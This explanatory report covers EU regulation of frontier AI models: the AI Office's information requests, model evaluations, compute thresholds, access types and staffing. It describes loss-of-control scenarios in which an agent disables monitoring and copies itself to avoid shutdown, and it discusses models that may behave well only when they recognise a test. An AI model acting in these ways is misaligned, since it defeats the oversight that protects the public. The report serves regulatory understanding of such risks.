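# Supranational regulation of frontier AI: oversight tools and the concentration of capability

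## What is a supranational AI regulator, and which risks is it meant to address?

A supranational AI regulator is a public body that can directly bind AI developers or governments in several countries without each country's consent to each decision. The European Commission, the executive of the 27-state European Union (EU), is the only body with such powers over the most capable AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission, working through its AI Office, to demand documents from developers, examine their models and fine them.

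The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These are large trained programs that can do many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its time. The company that develops a model and places it on the market is its provider. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by how much computation was used to train them, have extra duties because of systemic risk. This is a risk of large-scale harm specific to models that capable.

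Few companies fall into this class. In 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, which providers may sign to show how they meet the Act's duties. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter* wrote in an accompanying statement that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would owe the extra duties. The three models they gave as examples came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American companies.

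### Whom each kind of institution can compel

A national government can compel anyone within reach of its courts and police. No other body in this field has powers as strong, but they weaken quickly beyond the country's borders, and a government may choose not to use them. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government, but it had no regulation to enforce when the chairs of the Code wrote about it in 2025. They still presented it as an example to follow because it had managed to hire experts from the leading laboratories.

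An intergovernmental body lets states cooperate, but it can act only as far as its members agree. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 AI documents from such bodies and from the EU. They include the Recommendation on AI of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, and a recommendation from UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and scientific agency, which is backed by 193 countries. Both recommendations are political commitments, not legal ones, and they address governments, so a company can ignore them without breaking any law. A treaty is stronger, but it binds only the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU and 18 countries signed it, but none of them had ratified it as of March 2026.

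Standards bodies write technical specifications but cannot compel anyone to follow them. Those specifications gain force when a law refers to them. In the EU, a European technical standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's official journal is called a harmonised standard, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Signatories of the Code of Practice get no such presumption. Standards bodies can also affect when a law applies. When the European standards for AI ran late, the EU postponed part of the AI Act.

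A supranational regulator can compel compliance across all its member states, much as a national government can within its own territory, but only on the subjects those states have handed over to it. Golpayegani and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO, because these bodies represent several countries. The narrower sense is more useful for determining whether a developer must answer a regulator's letter.

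### Why the EU is the one working case

The AI Act gets its force from being a regulation, which under Article 288 of the EU's founding treaty takes effect without further law from the member states. As Golpayegani and colleagues explain, it binds governments and every person and company operating on the EU's single market, and people can rely on it in ordinary national courts. The member states consented to this when they signed the treaties, and their ministers adopted the Act together with the European Parliament. No single government can then veto what the Commission asks of a particular company.

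The EU AI Act also reaches companies outside Europe. *Article 2* covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, so a developer in San Francisco that offers its model in Paris has the same duties as a French one. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) add in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act extends to AI whose outputs people use within the EU. But the Act does not cover a developer that keeps both its model and the model's outputs out of Europe. This gap matters for a risk like loss of control, because a model can do harm in Europe without being on sale there.

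The opening recitals of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) give the fear of a fragmented market as a reason for acting at EU level, since some member states had begun to explore AI rules of their own. Under the same recitals, member states may not add their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows it, although general laws on matters such as employment or the protection of minors still apply. The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, followed the pattern of European product safety law. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models only later in the negotiations. Those rules are the basis for the world's only supranational regulator of frontier AI.

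### Loss of control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Suppose a company sets an AI agent, a model that takes actions by itself over many steps, to keep a data centre running at full speed. The agent detects that a monitoring program is slowing the machines and turns the program off. Engineers notice and shut the agent down, but it has already copied itself to another server, where it keeps running.

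Both parts of the definition have to hold. Gardhouse and colleagues open their article with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, announced that it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer, and tried to contact the company's security team when it learned that it was a computer program. It had clearly strayed from its instructions, but it was only running a vending machine, and staff could have unplugged it at any moment. The regulatory concern is about systems that stray from their instructions and can't be shut down so easily.

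The European Commission's Code of Practice requires every signatory to consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code lists several possible sources of loss of control, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and models that build other models without human direction. The EU AI Act itself is vaguer. Its *Recital 110* mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models.

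### Concentration of capability

Capability is concentrated when few companies or countries hold the most capable models and the means to make them. The reasons to worry about concentration among companies differ from the reasons to worry about it among countries.

One concern about concentration among companies is dependence. If banks, hospitals and ministries all build on three or four models, each provider can raise its prices, change its terms or withdraw the service, and a fault in one model affects thousands of products at once. Another concern is unaccountable power. The people who run such a company decide what its model will refuse, what it recommends and whom it serves, but the public did not elect them and cannot remove them. Competition would constrain them to some degree, but a concentrated market lacks it.

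When capability is concentrated in one country, the concern is coercion. A government with jurisdiction over the leading developers or their chipmakers can cut off other states' access to frontier AI, or threaten to. The threat is more effective the more those states rely on the technology. Citizens elsewhere have no vote on how that government behaves. A remedy for one kind of concentration can leave the other untouched. Ten rival developers in a single country, for example, would reduce the power of any one company but do very little to reduce other countries' dependence on that country.

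The EU's rules treat the two risks unequally. The Code includes "concentration of power", alongside public mental health and the environment, in a long list of examples that signatories draw on when they look for further risks. Recital 110 does not mention it, and comes closest with harm to "democratic processes, public and economic security". This may be partly because the definition of systemic risk concerns harm that arises from what a model can do, and examining a model does not show how many competitors its owner has.

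### Four tools

Regulators and their critics argue over four tools. Information gathering means obtaining documents and answers from developers, through standing duties to report or formal demands. In an evaluation, the regulator or experts it appoints test a model to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards work. Licensing forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a model, until a public authority approves it. Enforcement covers the orders and penalties for developers that break the rules, up to taking a model off the market.

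The Commission has three of the four powers over general-purpose models, lacking only licensing. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes these powers as a sequence that escalates from requests for information through evaluations to corrective measures, backed by fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that a provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. The provider does not have to wait for permission to continue.

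### How the law took effect

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains enforcement powers over those providers |
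| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices |

For a year, providers of general-purpose models had legal duties that nobody could enforce. The AI Office talked to them informally during this period, and most of the relevant companies signed the Code.

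The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a simplification law that the Parliament and the Council of ministers adopted in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to the dates in the table, because the standards and many of the national authorities that would have to apply them were late. These duties cover AI in sensitive uses and do not directly concern frontier models as such. The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, but it widened the AI Office's remit.

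### Who does what in the EU

Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls enforcement a hybrid, split between the Commission and the member states. The split follows a distinction between models, which are trained programs, and systems, which are products built around them, such as chatbots.

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. The decision that created the Office, available on EUR-Lex, made it part of the Commission's department for communication networks and technology, under that department's annual management plan, rather than an independent agency. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, it employs more than 125 people in six units. One unit works on AI safety, while others promote robotics, innovation and AI in health, so the Office both supervises the industry and promotes it.

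In the European Union, national authorities supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office now has exclusive charge of systems developed by the same corporate group as their underlying model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. If a small firm builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, the national authority supervises the tool and the Office supervises the model, but if OpenAI sells the tool itself, the Office supervises both. Exceptions remain for regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts, police, border agencies and banks. A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to intervene, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

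The AI Board, an advisory body with a representative from each member state, coordinates the national authorities and gives opinions. The Commission must take "utmost account" of these opinions when it judges a code of practice, but the Board cannot give the AI Office orders. The Scientific Panel, also advisory, has 60 independent experts and had recently met for the first time when the European Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* in August 2026. Its members advise the AI Office and can send it a qualified alert, a formal warning of systemic risk that can lead to an evaluation of the model.

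In May 2026, while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, Christoph warned that the new tasks from a wider remit would strain an office already short of staff. The final text entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but without prejudice to the EU's budget procedure, so it does not guarantee a specific amount.

The Omnibus also lets the Office's officials enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff, but only for the AI systems in the Office's charge, not for general-purpose models. If a company refuses entry, the Office still depends on the national authority, which must help and call the police where appropriate. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the Office must apply for it. The judge may check that the coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision was lawful. The power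 of entry covers premises in the EU, so it does not extend to the headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in California.

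## How does the regulator find out what developers are building?

The AI Office gets most of its information about a frontier model from the company that built it. That information starts with the amount of computation used to train the model, and the company has to disclose very little if that amount is low enough.

### The compute threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must then meet the extra duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for classifying a model as general-purpose, if it can generate language, images or video. An earlier draft had suggested 10²², as the law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025).

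A developer can estimate its figure before training begins. For an ordinary language model the usual approximation is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

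Meta's Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, fall on both sides of the systemic-risk line. The middle one has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a little under two thirds of the threshold. The largest has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

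This one is almost four times over. Size alone doesn't decide the matter, since the 70-billion-parameter model would also have crossed the line if Meta had trained it on 24 trillion tokens. (Meta released both before August 2025, and the Act gives providers of such older models until August 2027 to comply.)

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will, according to the Commission's annotated copy of *Article 52*. The second trigger usually comes first, because companies plan large training runs well ahead and set the computing power aside at the start. *Recital 112* of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives this planning as the reason for early notice. The Commission should therefore hear of a frontier model while it is still in training, or earlier. The trade news site PPC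 Land reports that the notification must include the estimated compute and the method behind the estimate.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, however, and some models are more capable than their training compute would lead one to expect. A developer can let a trained model work longer on each question, writing out and checking many steps before it answers. The compute used for this does not count towards a training threshold.

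Distillation is another way to build a capable model while staying under the compute threshold. A small model learns from the outputs of a large one and gains much of its ability with relatively little computation. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the computation used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the threshold, but the amount is small. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a teacher model with 400 billion parameters that writes a trillion tokens uses about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold.

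The compute total only partly captures later training. It includes the provider's own fine-tuning before release. But under the Commission's guidelines, a different company that further trains an openly available model generally becomes a provider in its own right only if it adds more than a third of the original compute. Far less extra training, for example in using tools, can change what a model can do.

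The Commission can partly make up for this by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. It can base this decision on test results, the number of users or the model's access to tools, according to its questions and answers on the Act. But it must first know enough about the model, and a company whose model is below the threshold has no duty to notify. Wrongly including a model is easier to fix, because a company whose model is above the threshold can argue in its notification that the model doesn't belong in the class. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new evidence.

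The notifications give a rough indication of how concentrated capability is. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, and such a list shows how few companies train models at that scale. It does not show who owns the chips or how much spare computing power each company has.

### What signatories of the Code hand over

Providers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold must keep technical documentation, but they have to give it to the AI Office only when asked. Above the threshold, a company that has signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must send the Office a good deal of information without being asked.

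The first document is a safety framework, which the company must have within four weeks of its notification. It explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what level of risk it would find unacceptable and what it would do at that point. The Office gets an unredacted copy. The framework must also set out who in the company is responsible for what. The Code divides these responsibilities into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for this part of the Code, on the grounds that it most needed clarifying.

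The framework also contains forecasts. A signatory has to define risk tiers, mostly by capability. For cyber-attacks, one tier might cover models that help a skilled attacker work faster, and the next might cover models that can break into a well-defended network unaided. The company must then estimate when it expects to have a model above the highest tier its models have already reached. It gives this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and states its assumptions. These forecasts are the only information the Office receives about anything beyond the next training run. But each company defines its own tiers, so the Office can't directly compare two forecasts to see which company will reach a given capability first.

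A model report covers a single model and explains what the model can do, how the company tested it, what the tests found, which safeguards are in place, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators. The company must send the report to the Office by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The Office may therefore first read the detailed case for a model's safety on the day the public starts using it.

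Finally, signatories report serious incidents. The deadline depends on the kind of harm, and for most kinds it runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's control | 5 days |
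| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The five-day rule is the important one for loss of control, but its weakness is that a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, such as a model copying itself to an outside server.

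Providers that have not signed, such as Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not, must also report incidents, but the Act's looser wording requires them to do so only "without undue delay". Outsiders can't easily tell whether any provider meets that standard. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the conduct of its agents, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

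### From conversation to formal request

When the documents leave something out, the Office prefers to ask informally. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its "first tool of choice" and said it would, if anything, intensify them after August 2026. It reserves its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

This approach has merit because the companies employ most of the people who understand these models, and an engineer in a meeting will often explain things that a lawyer would strike from a written answer. Conversations can also start before anyone knows exactly what to ask for. But a company can decline to discuss a subject, and the public learns almost nothing about what the Office asked or accepted.

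A company has a legal duty to answer a request for information under Article 91. As Christoph explains, the Office can send one to any provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for false or misleading answers. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, so the Office has a contact there even when the people who know the answer work elsewhere.

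According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a first request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. This resembles EU competition law, where the Commission can start with a "simple request" and follow it with a binding decision. The sequence gives a slow company extra time, which is tolerable when the question is about copyright policy but less so when it is about a model that is already misbehaving.

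### The Scientific Panel's alerts

The Scientific Panel can prompt the Office to act. The Commission appointed the panel's members on 1 June 2026, and they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Their strongest tool is the qualified alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground lets the panel flag a capable model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

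The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Any panel member can start preparing one, but issuing it takes a simple majority of the whole panel, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are full. The alert must state the facts and the reasons for concern. Once it is complete, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The Office can ask for more information before the alert is complete, so in practice it has some control over its deadline. If it decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, and a rapporteur and two other panel members advise on the measure. Otherwise, it closes the alert.

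An alert therefore can't force an investigation. But it can put a majority of the EU's chosen experts on record as worried about a particular model, and the Office would find it awkward to have ignored them if the model later caused harm. The rules do not require anyone to publish the alert, though, and a secret alert puts less pressure on the Office.

Getting evidence is harder for the panel than voting. It cannot question a company directly. A rapporteur who wants the Commission to send an Article 91 request needs the backing of a third of the members, 20 of 60, and must show that the panel cannot do its task without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The Office can still refuse, and it considers the company's trade secrets when it decides. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task see the answers, for a limited time and through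 a secure channel. These precautions are sensible for documents that a rival or a foreign intelligence service would like to read, but they also mean that most of the members voting on an alert will not have seen the confidential evidence for it and must rely on their colleagues or on public research.

### Staff and customers

Employees know things that their company's reports leave out. The European Commission has opened a Whistleblower Tool that lets people who work with providers securely report possible violations of the Act, and it promises to keep their reports confidential. Businesses that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for reporting its provider. There is also a general complaint tool, but it covers the AI systems that the Office supervises.

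The staff channel is the most valuable one for learning about loss-of-control risks. A researcher may know that her team skipped a test before a launch, or that an agent got out of its test environment and the company decided not to count it as a serious incident. No document that reaches the Office would reveal either. Confidentiality protects her only until someone guesses who made the report, which may not take long in a team of ten. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive, which bars employers from retaliating, to people who report breaches of the Act. But the directive works through member states' national laws, so it is of doubtful use to an engineer in San Francisco, whose contract and dismissal fall under American law. Most of the people who build frontier models are in that position.

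### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the Office, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It fits with what Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in an interview for a Euractiv article of 26 August, where she described the requests as that week's news. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) covered the same requests later, on 1 September.

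Accounts also differ on which companies received which questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cited a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, and described the requests as covering safety, security and training methods together. According to Euractiv, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but the questions about safety and security went to some developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's version is more plausible because the drafters of the Code expected only 5 to 15 providers to have safety duties. It is also compatible with Mätzler's account that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra obligations.

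According to Virkkunen, the Commission's safety questions began with how developers protect their models, both digitally and physically, from theft by people or by an AI. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after its public release. All of these questions bear on loss of control, the theft question most directly, because a developer can no longer shut down a model that has been stolen or has copied itself elsewhere.

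The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Euractiv reported that many of the published summaries contained little detail.

Virkkunen would not name the recipients, but said some providers had received no safety request because the Office was already in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen, writing in mid-September, also reported that the requests had gone mainly to companies outside the informal talks. The Commission had not disclosed at that point whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. If neither had, the Office directed its first compulsory questions at the least forthcoming companies and relied on informal talks with the two best-known frontier developers. By mid-October both had received requests about incidents involving their agents, according to a Euronews report cited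 in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

### Checking what developers declare

Nearly all the information described so far comes from the developer, which calculates the compute, runs most of the tests, defines the risk tiers and decides whether an incident was serious. Three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this in an open letter to the EU's heads of government, with support from the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the groups propose that, because the most demanding duties rest on self-declaration, the EU should build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for instance about compute use and evaluation results.

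Self-declaration gives the Office some means of catching dishonesty. It can check a company's forecast, risk assessment and incident report against one another, and a whistleblower or customer may supply a document that contradicts them. A company that lies in reply to a formal request also risks a heavy penalty. But these checks don't catch honest mistakes. If a company's tests fail to bring out a dangerous ability, or its model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the company will report in good faith that it found no problem, and its documents will be consistent. For loss of control, such mistakes are probably a bigger worry than dishonesty.

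Claims about compute are easier to check because compute leaves physical traces. A leading AI chip of 2023 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and might sustain 40 per cent of that in training. At that rate, ten thousand chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach a total of 10²⁵ in about 29 days. A hundred thousand chips would take about three days. An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre holds, and how long they ran, can calculate the most computation that any model trained there could have used.

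That ceiling is loose, because the same chips are also used to serve customers and run experiments. To tell one large training run from a hundred small ones, the Office would need logs from the data centre's operator, or chips that keep tamper-proof records of their work. Much of the hardware is outside the EU, so the Office would also need help from foreign companies or governments. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, considers compute governance the most likely route to mutual accountability on AI, but it is referring to states that want to check one another's compliance with a treaty.

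The AI Office would gain fairly little from checking compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code and have little reason to pretend that their best models fall below the compute threshold. An audit would matter for a company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, or for one that never notifies the Commission.

Checking test results would be more useful but takes more work. A model's score depends on how hard the testers tried, including how many attempts they allowed, which tools they provided, and whether they first trained the model a little for the task. The Office could demand these details and the raw test records under Article 91, and have its own experts look for results that a summary missed. That would expose careless testing without requiring access to the model. The Office would need that access to run a better test and find out whether the result changes.

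## Can the regulator test a frontier model itself?

The AI Office has been able to test frontier models since August 2026, and it can demand deeper access than outside testers usually get. By early December there was no public sign that it had done so. The unit that would run the tests has about 40 people. Even a careful test can miss a dangerous ability.

### How an evaluation starts

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Office two grounds for an evaluation. The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider is meeting its legal duties, but it must first request documents under Article 91 and find the information insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level without a prior request, but only in models in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 92* specifically lists a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel as a reason for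 such an investigation, though the Office can start one without an alert.

In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board. It may then hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures. The dialogue can save the testers weeks of repeating what the company has already tried, but it also warns the company that a test is coming. The company could use the warning to fix a real weakness, or it could train the model on likely test questions, which would make the model look safer without making it safer.

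If the Office still wants access, the Commission issues a formal request that contains much the same details as a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent or €7.5 million, but the Article contains no such tier. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, points out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) that a company can be fined just for blocking an evaluation, so it can't defend itself by showing that its model was harmless. But the Office can't take access itself, because its power to enter premises does not extend to general-purpose models.

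In early December 2026, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, a spokesperson said (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Each company had received two requests and answered both by 25 November (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*). Until the Commission finds those answers insufficient, it can't use the compliance ground against either company, though it could already use the systemic-risk ground. The spokesperson's statement covers only these two companies, and Article 92 does not oblige the Commission to announce an evaluation, so a test of another provider's model could be under way.

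It is also unsettled whether the Office can test an unreleased model. The Next Web wrote in August that the Commission can demand an evaluation before a model's release in the region. But the Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think this exemption puts testing out of the Office's reach. If they are right, the Office can't examine a model during the months when only the company's staff use it, even though it can escape then too.

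### What each kind of access can show

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists six kinds of access to a model, and the Commission must choose what suits the purpose of the evaluation. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Office gained its powers. Each kind of access lets a tester establish something that the ones before it do not, but a later kind doesn't always include the earlier ones. Someone who has only the source code, for example, can't run the model.

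A provider might report that its model cannot copy itself to an outside server. Testers with access through an application programming interface (API), the connection that ordinary business customers use, can set up practice servers and instruct the model to copy itself. If it succeeds, the provider's claim is false, but if it doesn't, the testers can't tell whether the model lacks the ability, declined to use it, or never received the instruction because a separate filter blocked it.

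Internal access helps separate these explanations. The regulation does not define the term, but the term presumably covers the versions and tools that the company's own staff use. Those may include a version without filters, or one from before the company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Staff may also see the full reasoning a model writes before it answers, which companies often hide from customers. In our example, the reasoning might include a way for the model to copy itself, even though its answer to the user was that it could not.

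Source code is the text of the programs that train the model, run it and connect it to tools. From the code, testers can learn whether the filter checks all of the model's traffic or only a sample, and whether the shutdown command depends on a program the model can alter. But they can learn little from it about how the model will behave, because that behaviour comes from parameters the model acquired in training and not, as in ordinary software, from instructions that programmers wrote.

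Testers who have the model's parameters, called weights, can train a copy of the model further. If a few hundred examples of successful copying are enough to make the model do it reliably, a thief could bring out the ability as easily as the testers did. Testers can also record the model's internal calculations, look for a pattern that appears when it recognises a test, suppress that pattern and see whether the model behaves differently. These methods are still immature.

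Weights are also the most dangerous thing for a company to hand over, since whoever steals them has the model. They can be too large for a single server, too. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Llama 3.1 model takes up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of chip memory in a standard server with eight leading AI chips from 2023. Most outside experts would therefore have to work on the company's machines or rented ones.

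Access to the hosting infrastructure (the servers and networks that run the model) lets testers confirm that they are testing the same model customers get, find out which employees can copy the weights, and look for an open route from the test environment to the internet. These checks matter for the provider's claim because a model that could never break through a well-built barrier may still get out through a badly configured one.

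The last kind of access on the list lets testers inspect and change the system's state while it runs. They can pause an agent mid-task, read its working files, alter one detail and let it continue. Suppose an agent was about to copy itself but stopped after opening a file that mentioned a safety exercise. The testers can restore the earlier state, delete the mention and run the agent again. If it then copies itself, they have good evidence that the mention had stopped it. With only API access, they would have to repeat the whole task and hope that the agent reached the same point.

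The European Commission's regulation adds that access may match or exceed what the company's employees have. A company therefore can't refuse on the ground that no outsider has ever had such access. But employees know where to look, and visiting experts would have to rely on them for directions. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). This would give officials time to learn their way around, but they might also come to see the company's problems as the company does.

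The Commission may also set minimum speeds for the connection. A slow connection can make a test impractical. For example, ten thousand agent runs of an hour each take about six weeks if the company allows ten at a time, and ten hours if it allows a thousand. More generally, the company must not impose limits, technical or otherwise, that materially impede the evaluation.

### Switching off the logs

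The Commission can require the company to disable any logging that would record the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the company could read the test questions and train the next version of its model to pass them. Some questions are also sensitive. A good set of questions about biological weapons shows which steps of the work experts consider hardest, so it should not be kept in a company's ordinary records.

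This power is risky because companies also rely on logs to notice when a model is doing something it shouldn't. If the testers switch the logs off and keep no equivalent record, nobody may be able to reconstruct an accident or settle a dispute about what the model did. The regulation allows disabling logs only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The draft referred to disabling "and removing" logging measures, as Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* noted, but the final text mentions only disabling them.

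### Who carries out the test

The Office's own staff can run an evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. It can find them through an open call, draw up a standing list, use an EU procurement procedure, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI company, any contracts the expert has had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months, and whether the expert has done evaluations for the Commission before. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. The company under evaluation can object to an expert, with reasons, but has no veto. Experts must also keep what they learn confidential and have adequate information security, which may be hard for a small university group that wants to handle model weights.

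The independence rules are difficult to apply in practice because non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research learned to test frontier models largely by working with the companies that build them, often before release. If the Commission applies the 12-month rule strictly, it will lose some of the people with the most relevant experience, but a looser application will leave it dependent on testers who need the same companies' goodwill for their next project.

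The Scientific Panel could give the regulator some help with testing. According to the European Commission, its members include specialists in testing capabilities, cyber-attacks and the measurement of compute, and on 9 October 2026 they held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on how well people can monitor models. But most of them work in academia, and few seem likely to leave their jobs for a test that lasts several months.

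### Staff and money

Published figures for the AI Office's size count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 36 | Staff of the unit that evaluates frontier models, July 2026 |
| More than 40 | Staff of the AI safety unit, shortly before August 2026 |
| More than 140 | Staff of the whole AI Office, shortly before August 2026 |
| 38 | Additional staff for the Office, announced on 31 July 2026 |
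| At least 160 | Staff needed to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to the think tank Pour Demain |

The figure of 36 comes from The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* takes the figures of 40 and 140 from Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament. The 36 and the 40 are probably counts of the same unit, made on different dates or by different rules. Virkkunen said that most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

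Pour Demain's recommendation of 160 staff, which Christoph cites, covers only the supervision of general-purpose models. It is easy to misread because the whole Office already has almost that many people. Today's equivalent is the safety unit plus the lawyers and other staff elsewhere in the Office who work on these models, so the shortfall is smaller than 120 people but probably much larger than 20. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone.

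The 38 additional staff described in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) will not close that gap. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission was still recruiting, and the Office also needs people for its wider remit. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported an earlier plan to hire 53 people for centralised enforcement and for a scheme in which companies try out AI under supervision. If the 38 posts are part of that plan, many of the new staff may never work on a frontier model.

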